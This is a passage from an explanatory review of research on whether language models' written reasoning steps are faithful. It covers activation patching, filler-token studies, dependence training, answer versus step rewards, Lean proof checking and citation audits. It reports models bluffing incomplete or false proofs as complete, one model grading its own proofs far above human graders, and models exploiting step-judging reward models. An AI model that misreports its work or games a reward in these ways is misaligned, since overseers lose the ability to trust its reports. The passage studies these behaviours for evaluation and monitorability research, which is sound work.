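1. The prompt includes the facts that Blim's teacher is Grunkum, that Grunkum's neighbour is Tavo and that Dresk's neighbour is Solp. It asks for the neighbour of Blim's teacher.
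2. The model writes "Grunkum" as its first step, then answers "Tavo".
3. In a second version of the prompt, Blim's teacher is Dresk. The researchers record the model's internal activity as it writes "Dresk".
4. They return to the first version and insert the recorded activity at the word "Grunkum". The text still reads "Grunkum".
5. The model continues. If it now answers "Solp", the step carried the answer.

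The patch counts as a success only if the model gives the exact answer predicted in advance. The real problems needed two to six lookups.

In Qwen3-4B, patching at the eighth of 36 layers produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patching at a random place. Editing the text of the same steps produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter.

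That conclusion is doubtful. To check the method, they also patched the fact in the prompt and let the model write all its steps again. This produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases, even though the model had no other source for the fact. So patching misses some real effects, and text editing scored above the maximum that patching seems able to detect. Dependence is also about what would happen if the *written* reasons were different, which text editing tests directly. Patching adds good evidence that the information travels through the model's internal activity at the step and that the model isn't just reacting to an odd-looking transcript.

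Patching succeeded less often in Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, than in Qwen3-4B. The smaller model's success rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on problems with six. The rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length.

The two studies measure difficulty differently, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Jia and Mu's finding that models depended more on the steps when tasks were harder. Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often a model gets a task wrong. On many of their questions, a model that can already produce the answer can dismiss a misleading step, while a model that can't has little else to use. In the lookup problems, no model has prior information about Blim, so there is reason to use the steps even in the shortest problems. Extra lookups make the problem longer but don't make the names any less familiar.

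The scoring also differs, because Jia and Mu count any wrong answer after a corrupted step, whereas a patch succeeds only if the model gets every later lookup right. A weak model has more chances to make a mistake on a longer problem. This probably isn't the whole explanation. Patches led to some other answer in at most 19% of cases, and if that limit also applies to the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B kept its original answer in most of its six-lookup problems. It may have gone back to the facts in the prompt after each step instead of relying on what it had written. Running both tests on the same problems would help to settle this.

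The models in these two studies all have between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. PaLM had 540 billion in 2022, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a frontier model would behave on the same tasks. A much larger model may need only a single pass to solve a problem that Llama-3.1-8B has to write out.

### Rows of dots and the wrong maze

If written steps help only by giving a model more computation, meaningless text might help as well. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2022 by prompting LaMDA to write a row of dots the same length as the equation needed to solve the problem, and then its answer. It got 6.4% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 6.5% when it answered immediately and 14.3% with a normal chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues also found no benefit from dots.

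Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use meaningless dots in place of reasoning steps. They trained a 34-million-parameter model to find pairs of numbers that add up to zero. The input was encoded, and the key for decoding it came last, so the model couldn't solve the problem while reading. It got 78.7% right when it had to answer immediately, 93.6% after writing dots and 95.1% after writing real intermediate steps.

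This fits the theory, although dots don't let a model carry out a longer sequence of steps. The model writes the same dot whatever it has worked out, so the dot carries no result back to the first layer. Each dot does add another column of layers working in parallel with the rest, which helps the model check many pairs of numbers at once. The extra columns wouldn't help with the five cups, where each position depends on the one before.

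Learning to use the dots was also hard. Pfau and colleagues' model learned this only when its training included worked solutions that broke the problem into independent parts.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models to write steps that look meaningful but belong to a different problem. The models were small transformers that found paths through mazes. One learned from examples that included a record of a standard search algorithm exploring the maze before finding the path. Another learned from examples that paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, about 50% of paths were valid for the model trained on correct records, about 52% for the one trained on mismatched records, and about 5% for a model trained on paths alone. On mazes made by a very different method, the model trained on mismatched records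 got 26% right, and the one trained on correct records got 2.5%.

A program checked the paths and search records against the maze, so these results don't depend on a judge's opinion. The steps greatly improved correctness without supporting the answer, since a search of one maze doesn't justify a particular path through another. The model may still have used what it wrote, because the record might have carried useful information in a form unrelated to its apparent meaning.

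It is much less clear that large models behave this way, though filler text does now help some of them. Ryan Greenblatt reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition maths rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler, such as a list of numbers counting upwards, before the model had to answer. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably. Opus 4.5's gain is real but modest, and Anthropic isn't known to have trained the model to use filler.

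The maze result seems to extend only in part. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Dacheng Li, Shiyi Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on long worked solutions. Using solutions with wrong final answers lowered its accuracy by only 3.2%, but shuffling or deleting steps did far more harm. So the model could learn from bad arguments if they were coherent, which is a much weaker result than learning equally well from an argument about a different problem. A model already trained on a great deal of ordinary text also has less need to use its steps in ways unrelated to their usual meaning than one trained only on mazes.

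### Answers with no written steps

Researchers can also test what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write out steps. Greenblatt did this with maths problems and reported the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take on problems that the model solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. These times are approximate because they rely on Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long the problems would take a good high-school competitor.

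Models have improved since then. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects newer evidence and reportedly estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50). The two estimates probably use different tasks, so their ratio wouldn't be a growth rate.

What predicts this ability is how well a model predicts text before any later training. Perplexity measures this. If a model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the *N* tokens that actually come next in some text, its perplexity is

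$$PP = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity to compare progress between companies.

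OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports a strong correlation, which draganover also found, between lower perplexity in the base model and better problem-solving without a chain of thought. The correlation doesn't explain how models solve the problems. Companies often lower perplexity by training larger models on more text, and larger models tend to have more layers, which would let them do more steps in sequence before writing anything. They may also have learned more facts and shortcuts, and so need fewer steps.

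OpenAI found that some changes to a model's design also help, which makes sense if the number of layers in sequence matters. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once. Like a chain of thought, looping gives a model more steps in sequence, but the model doesn't have to write anything.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active at the answer when five small models answered directly and when they wrote a chain of thought first. Many were the same. Removing these shared features from the direct run made the answer much less probable, while removing random other features had little effect. So the models seem to rely on many of the same features either way, at least on the questions tested, where both methods gave the same answer. In some cases the chain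 of thought never mentioned concepts that had mattered to the answer.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out steps does not need the steps it writes, even if they are sound. As models improve, this will be true of more and harder problems.

### Training models to depend on their steps

Very small models show how training can create dependence or remove it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained transformers with three layers on sums in which the numbers wrap around at 97, such as

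$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

Suppose the researchers change the written 18 to 30. A model that works from the written step will answer 30 − 19 = 11, while one that skips the step and works from the original question will still answer 96.

With error-free training data, the models could have got perfect results either by using the written middle step or by working directly from the question, but they learned to use the step. Wang, Alazali and Zhong think this is because using it requires one operation instead of two. They then put random errors into the middle step of some training examples. The models kept using the step up to a certain error rate, and increasingly worked from the question above that rate. The result suggests that models learn to depend on written steps when those steps are reliable in the training data. It is unknown whether the same threshold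 exists for models trained on ordinary text.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, try to strengthen dependence in existing models. Their goal is that the question *Z* should affect the answer *Y* only through the chain of thought *X*:

$$P(Y \mid Z, X) = P(Y \mid X)$$

Ordinary models don't meet this condition, because they can look back at the question while writing the answer. CASE trains the model on ordinary worked examples and three altered kinds: questions paired with a chain of thought that supports a different answer, questions with a misleading cue added, and chains of thought with no question. In each altered example, the model learns to give the answer that the chain supports. When the model answers a new question, CASE masks the question once the chain of thought is complete, but leaves any multiple-choice options visible.

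Wang, Yao and colleagues tested dependence in several ways. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with dots and counted how often the answer changed. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes when dots replace the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 13.6% |
| New training only | 88.8% | 14.0% |
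| Mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Both | 86.8% | 62.4% |

By this measure, nearly all of the improvement comes from the mask. This is unsurprising because, with the question hidden and the chain removed, the model has little left except the answer options, and a random guess among four options would differ from the original answer 75% of the time. The measure does show that the answer now depends more on the chain, but it would do so even if the model had learned nothing about using reasons well.

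The training had a larger effect on another test, which kept the chain of thought but swapped in a different question. The original model changed its answer in 32.4% of cases. The new training alone reduced this to 18.8%, and both parts of the method together reduced it to 0.8%. On the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA, however, the full method raised the rate from 38.2% to 48.0%. For these questions, the mask has to leave the statement visible because the model needs to know what it is judging.

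The mask seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Adding it to the trained model lowered accuracy by 2 points on ARC-Challenge, or just ten of 500 test questions, and by 0.2 points on an easier set. Across three models and four benchmarks, CASE averaged 74.9%, compared with 70.3% for the original models, though it had the advantage of training on each benchmark. It also needs a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the training examples.

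Even with the mask, the answer can depend on information that the words of the chain leave out. The model writes the chain while the question is still visible, so its internal activity at those words can contain further information about the question, as Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. A reader can't see that information, much as a reader can't see what a model computes over a row of dots.

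A more serious problem is that a model made to follow its chain will also follow a bad one. CASE trains models to give wrong answers when the chain supports them, and the mask prevents the models from checking the question before they answer. Gemma recovered from 96% of the errors that Jia and Mu put into its GSM8K working, partly because it could still refer back to the question. Wang, Yao and colleagues measure accuracy with chains that the model wrote itself, but they don't report accuracy when one of those chains contains a mistake, which is where extra dependence could do the most harm.

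Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for chains of thought that carry information about its own output, without needing labels or an outside judge. They report that it made the chain more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose chains had no obvious problems. But a chain that contained the answer in its first line and no reasons for it would also carry a lot of information about the output.

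## Mathematical proof: rewarding right answers and checking steps

Developers can reward good arguments more directly in mathematics than in any other field. A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, or check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

Developers train most reasoning models partly with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a common version, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each solution with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the tokens in a solution more probable if it scored above the average and less probable if it scored below. If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it.

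In outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the final answer, so every token in a solution gets the same credit or blame. A model that wrote 6 + 9 = 14 and still gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59 would earn the full reward, and the wrong step would become more likely. *FaithRL* (2026) makes this objection and adds that sound steps are penalized when the final answer is wrong. In process supervision, the reward depends on each step.

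Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared rewarding right answers with checking steps on GSM8K's school maths problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. People read solutions that reached the right answer and marked the first major mistake, if there was one.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
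| Rewards for right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two methods produced about the same share of wrong answers, but the model trained only on answers reached more of its right answers through faulty steps. The size of that gap is uncertain because the 19.8% is an average over raters. It would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

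The reward model in the bottom row is a second model that scores solutions. It learned only from whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the answer labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that this is specific to GSM8K. A reward model trained on step labels did about as well, with 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty solutions.

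Step labels mattered more on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They then trained a version of GPT-4 to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. A single doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. For example, five steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give a score of 0.19.

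When this reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. These figures measure whether the final answers were correct, as graded by a program. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

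Training against such a judge is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) cites later work in which models learned to exploit quirks in the step judge, raising their rewards without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned judge, which predicts whether a step is right, from a program, which can check the step if it is in a form the program can read.

### Full proofs, from 2025 to 2026

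By early 2025, reasoning models matched top human contestants in competitions where each answer is just a number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. The researchers gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and four people with olympiad experience graded the solutions, with two graders for each problem. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%.

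The graders most often found flawed logic, including crucial steps that a model had dismissed as trivial. Models also checked a pattern on a few small numbers and asserted that it always held, which can be enough to guess a numerical answer but isn't a proof. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a problem's conditions, then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that rewards a single boxed answer.

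The models presented almost every solution as complete, and other models were poor at identifying the incomplete ones. Human graders gave o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points out of 42. When o3-mini graded its own proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave them 19.5.

These results went out of date quickly. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also requires full proofs. In March 2026, according to Enterprise DNA, a jury of three models gave GPT-5.4 a score of 95.24% on that year's USAMO. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks at the IMO. RedNote said it had submitted the solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Only 7 of the 666 human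 contestants got full marks, according to *Наздогнав людей* ("Caught up with humans"), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

Scores on research problems, which are harder, also rose fast. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten problems basically right in a test organised by leading mathematicians (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Scientific American). MathArena, a testing platform run largely by the same group as *Proof or Bluff?*, has retired its olympiad benchmarks and now takes questions from recent research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on MathArena's current tests rose from just under 20%, for GPT-5, to 80.6%, for GPT-6.1 Sol, in about a year.

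One of these tests asks models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grading model only has to check whether a response claims a proof. On the August 2026 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. On a separate set of questions, it presented all its wrong answers as guesses. The bluffing seen in 2025 is therefore not an unavoidable result of how these models work. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model tested, still sometimes claims to have proved false statements.

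### What a proof assistant checks

Human graders are slow, and model graders can be wrong. A proof assistant avoids both problems by requiring a proof in a formal language. The best known is Lean. This is a complete proof in Lean of the rule behind the earlier example about rain:

```
theorem streets_wet (p q : Prop) (h : p → q) (hp : p) : q := h hp
```

Here, *p* could stand for "it rained" and *q* for "the streets are wet". The line assumes *h*, a proof that if it rained then the streets are wet, and *hp*, a proof that it rained. The claim, *q*, comes after the last colon before `:=`, and the proof, which applies *h* to *hp*, comes after `:=`. Lean checks that *h* takes a proof of *p*, that *hp* is one, and that the result is a proof of *q*. All three hold, so Lean accepts the theorem.

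Now suppose someone argues backwards, from wet streets to rain:

```
theorem it_rained (p q : Prop) (h : p → q) (hq : q) : p := h hq
```

Lean rejects this because *h* needs a proof of *p* and *hq* is a proof of *q*. It doesn't matter how persuasive the argument sounds or who wrote it. Real proofs can run to many thousands of lines, and other programs may help write them, but a small core program checks every step in this mechanical way.

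In November 2026, OpenAI released its AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, along with a Lean version. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, the shortest route along the edges from one corner to the opposite one takes three edges. The conjecture held that, for any polytope with *d* dimensions and *n* sides, the shortest route between any two corners never takes more edges than some fixed polynomial in *d* and *n*. The model constructed polytopes with 2*d* sides that break every such limit.

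People had tried to solve the problem for years. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, admits to not having looked at the proof but writes, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." A specialist can reasonably accept a major result in their own field without looking at the proof if it has such a certificate, because the certificate settles whether the steps support the conclusion.

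The Lean version doesn't explain the proof, and Kalai mentions that a colleague, Jesús De Loera, is planning an online seminar to study the new results. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked a May 2026 disproof of another geometry conjecture and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Many of OpenAI's other proofs have no Lean version, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of those "could have issues".

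When OpenAI announced a Lean-certified proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, Scientific American wrote that the certificate "all but guarantees its correctness". Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the formal statement means what people think it means, which Lean can't check. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. So the obvious Lean translation of "if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b*" is false for natural numbers, even though the statement is true in school arithmetic.

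A worse mistake is to state a theorem with an impossible assumption. No polygon has only two sides, so Lean would accept a proof that every two-sided polygon has a million corners. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the theorem's assumptions and the definitions of terms such as "polytope" and "edge", and confirm that the proof adds no extra axioms. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

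A certificate also says nothing about dependence or faithfulness, though neither affects whether the theorem is true.

### Whether reward training adds ability

Reward training clearly raises scores. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only draws out those that the base model already had, and they usually argue about it using a measure called pass@*k*. Sample *n* solutions to a problem and count the *c* that are right. The chance that a random *k* of them include at least one right solution is

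$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance that all *k* are wrong. With 10 solutions of which 1 is right, pass@1 is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1, and pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many tries. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a second problem 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single try (pass@1) has risen from 17.5% to 45%. But with 100 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

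*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

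With so many tries, a model could reach a right answer by luck. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems. For most of the problems they checked, the base model had produced at least one solution with valid working.

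In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on a set of MATH problems. Rewarding right answers raised its score by about 29 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers by about 24, and rewarding at random by about 21. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from something the model could already do. Part of it seems to have come from working through problems in computer code without running the code, which the model did more often after training with any of these rewards. Wrong-answer and random rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families. These results are good evidence that researchers shouldn't draw general conclusions from Qwen models alone, but weaker evidence about reward training in general.

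The main reply is that these experiments stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of maths, code, science and logic problems. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed at every attempt, which is hard to describe as drawing out an existing ability. But the starting model had already learned from a larger reasoning model's solutions, so the comparison was not with a plain base model.

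An experiment by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), reported in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, supports a middle position. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on eight kinds of puzzle, such as small sudokus and rotating a grid of numbers. With rewards for right answers alone, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. When the model first studied worked solutions from o3-mini, with the final answers left out of the training, the same rewards raised accuracy to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more examples. In this experiment, the rewards could build on methods the small model had already learned, but didn't lead it to discover those methods itself.

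Part of the disagreement is about how many tries should count. A base model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited tries it would eventually write any proof, including the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, but nobody would call that an ability. Training that raises the chance of success from one in a trillion to one in two adds an ability in every sense that matters to a user. The more modest gains that Yue and colleagues studied are closer to elicitation, since a few hundred tries are practical. Those tries are also useful in mathematics, where Lean can pick out the one good proof. Without a checker, having 256 different answers helps a user little more than having none.

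### What rewarding answers does to the written steps

Rewarding right answers might make the written steps less informative, even if it improves the answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites a finding that standard RLVR reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The figure comes from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which reports a narrower result than that.

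Han and colleagues plant a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's chain of thought, then let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model must meet two conditions. Its position must stay the same from the planted argument through to the answer, unless it explicitly identifies the flaw, and the planted argument must change either its later reasoning or its answer. OpenAI's o3 judged the positions, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with it. For two families of models with 7 billion parameters, the share of faithful cases was:

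| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitation only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Answer rewards only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The drops of 10 and 14 points appear when developers add rewards after imitation. In the one model family where Han and colleagues could test rewards applied directly to the base model, faithfulness barely changed.

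Their measure also differs from faithfulness as defined earlier, because it combines consistency with a kind of dependence. Across the twelve models in their main test, most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument. Often the model dropped the bad argument without saying so and gave its own answer. Training on right answers encourages this, since recovering from a mistake earns the reward whether or not the model mentions it. By the printed definition, a model would also fail if it openly pointed out the flaw and kept its original answer throughout, because the planted argument had changed nothing. A lower score could therefore partly reflect models getting better at resisting bad arguments. Silent corrections still leave readers with an argument for one answer followed by a different answer.

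Basu and Chakraborty's own experiment suggests the opposite. They removed one sentence at a time from models' chains of thought and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, it changed 87.5% of the time for o4-mini and over 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.4. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter. But the models also differ in many other ways. Basu and Chakraborty also inferred from Grok 4's behaviour that its reasoning mode was not trained this way, so that part of their evidence is circular. Comparing versions of one model, as Han and colleagues did, better isolates the effect of training.

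Yu and colleagues did this too, and measured dependence more directly. They cut off the chain of thought after each token and recorded how probable the final answer was at that point. Their score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k,\ p_T)$$

where *T* is the length of the chain, $p_k$ is the probability of the answer after *k* tokens, and *JS* (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far $p_k$ is from its final value. A score near zero means the model was as sure of its answer before writing the steps as after. As a rough test of support, they also checked whether GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer from the steps alone as from the steps and the question together.

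Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer rewards on 40 kinds of problem. Dependence fell on 19 of them, and the score for support fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On problems where both ended up low, a model they trained to answer without a chain of thought did about as well. This suggests that answer rewards preserve the steps only where the model needs them. On geometry problems, for instance, the chain-of-thought model wrote out real calculations, while on grid puzzles it often wrote a vague plan and then the answer.

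*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also found that, in models that read images, faithfulness generally fell as reward training went on. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that, in small models, answer-only rewards increased the number of unfaithful steps in chains of thought that ended in right answers.

The natural remedy is to add a second reward for good steps, but results so far are mixed. Yu and colleagues rewarded either dependence or their measure of support alongside the answer, and both improved with no loss of accuracy. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that rewards for correctness and faithfulness largely cancelled each other out when given equal weight. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reward for dependence had no measurable effect. The suggested explanation is that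 a model can earn this reward by depending on the *presence* of a chain of thought, whatever the chain contains. A model could similarly raise Yu and colleagues' measure of dependence by learning to answer badly whenever its chain is cut short.

### Claims that no program can check

All of these rewards require a problem with a known answer or a program that can test an answer. Computer code partly qualifies because a program can run it, but passing the tests shows only that the code works on the cases tested. Most other claims can't be checked in either way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that even when an AI agent is carrying out a task, it is often unclear whether a single action was right, so this has to be estimated from the outcome.

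Writing the argument in a formal language doesn't solve this. Take the earlier claim that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores. Lean could confirm that this follows from two premises: that music lessons raise maths scores, and that schools should fund whatever does. But it would accept the proof even if lessons had no effect on scores. Finding out whether they do requires evidence from outside the argument.

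## Retrieval: whether cited sources support the answer

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in a model's input so that it can answer from them. For example, a model asked whether music lessons raise maths scores can search for evidence. AI search engines work this way, as do deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a simple version for a benchmark called ALCE:

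1. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each.
2. Someone asks a question, such as when the US broke away from England.
3. A search program finds the 100 passages that best match the question.
4. The top five go into the model's prompt, numbered, with an instruction to answer the question and cite them.
5. The model writes its answer and puts the numbers of the passages it is citing after each statement.

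A reader can ask whether a cited passage supports the statement, and also whether the model wrote the statement because of the passage, which is a kind of dependence.

### Scoring eight citations

ALCE measures support with two scores. Let *s* be a statement and *C* the set of passages it cites. A function φ(premise, hypothesis) returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the share of statements that cite at least one passage and for which

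$$\phi(C, s) = 1$$

so the cited passages, taken together, have to entail the whole statement. Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation *c* scores 0 if its statement failed the recall test, or if

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

that is, if *c* can't support the statement alone and the other citations can manage without it.

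Here is an invented answer about emperor penguins, with five statements and eight citations to passages A to F:

| Statement | What the cited passages contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the tallest penguin. | A states this. B covers only its diet. | Yes | A |
| It lives in Antarctica and eats fish. | C covers where it lives, B what it eats. | Yes | B, C |
| It can dive below 500 metres. | D mentions diving but gives no depth. | No | None |
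| The male incubates the egg. | E and F both state this. B does not. | Yes | E, F |
| The female goes to sea to feed. | No citation | No | None |

Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, and citation precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. Emperor penguins can dive below 500 metres, so the third statement is correct but unsupported.

In ALCE, φ is an entailment classifier called TRUE, a language model trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first entails the second. It agreed with people on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Entailment is a stricter standard than support. The puddle under the car made a leaking radiator more probable without entailing it, so a classifier like this would score the puddle as no evidence.

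Better citation support doesn't necessarily make answers more correct. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. But the share of the reference answers included in its responses barely changed, from 40.4% to 40.2%.

### What the audits found

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 people check four search engines' answers to 1,450 queries. The engines included Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the NASA page it cited reported only that Webb had confirmed its first such planet. Answers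 that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because engines that copied from their sources cited them accurately but often strayed from the question.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that checks whether cited sources support medical answers. It generates questions like those on medical forums, splits each answer into statements, and uses a language model to compare the statements with the cited sources. An early version covered five models, 1,200 questions and over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the language model's judgments matched the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*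 (2026) gives the published results for seven models, in which the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

Support rates are usually lower for whole responses than for individual statements, because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If each response had ten statements, each with an independent 93% chance of being supported, about half of all responses would fail.

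Later audits cover newer systems. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search engines and deep-research agents in August 2025. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models running as deep-research agents. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results.

| Audit | Sample | Judge | Supported by the cited page |
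|---|---|---|---|
| Venkit and colleagues | 303 questions, nine systems | GPT-5 (correlation of 0.62 with people on 100 checks) | 31% to 79% of citations |
| Onweller and colleagues | 130 research queries, 14 models | A language model, calibrated by a manual review of 50 to 100 verdicts | 24% to 77% of cited claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, 12,175 cited statements | HallOumi, a classifier (agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements) | 47% of cited statements, or 57% after correction |

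Agnoli and colleagues corrected their figure because HallOumi was stricter than people. Of the 100 statements, people considered 67 supported. HallOumi passed 51 of those 67 and 3 of the other 33. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi's 47.1% should therefore equal

$$\frac{51}{67}\,p + \frac{3}{33}\,(1-p)$$

which gives *p* = 56.7%. With only 100 statements checked by people, the uncertainty is large (45% to 69%).

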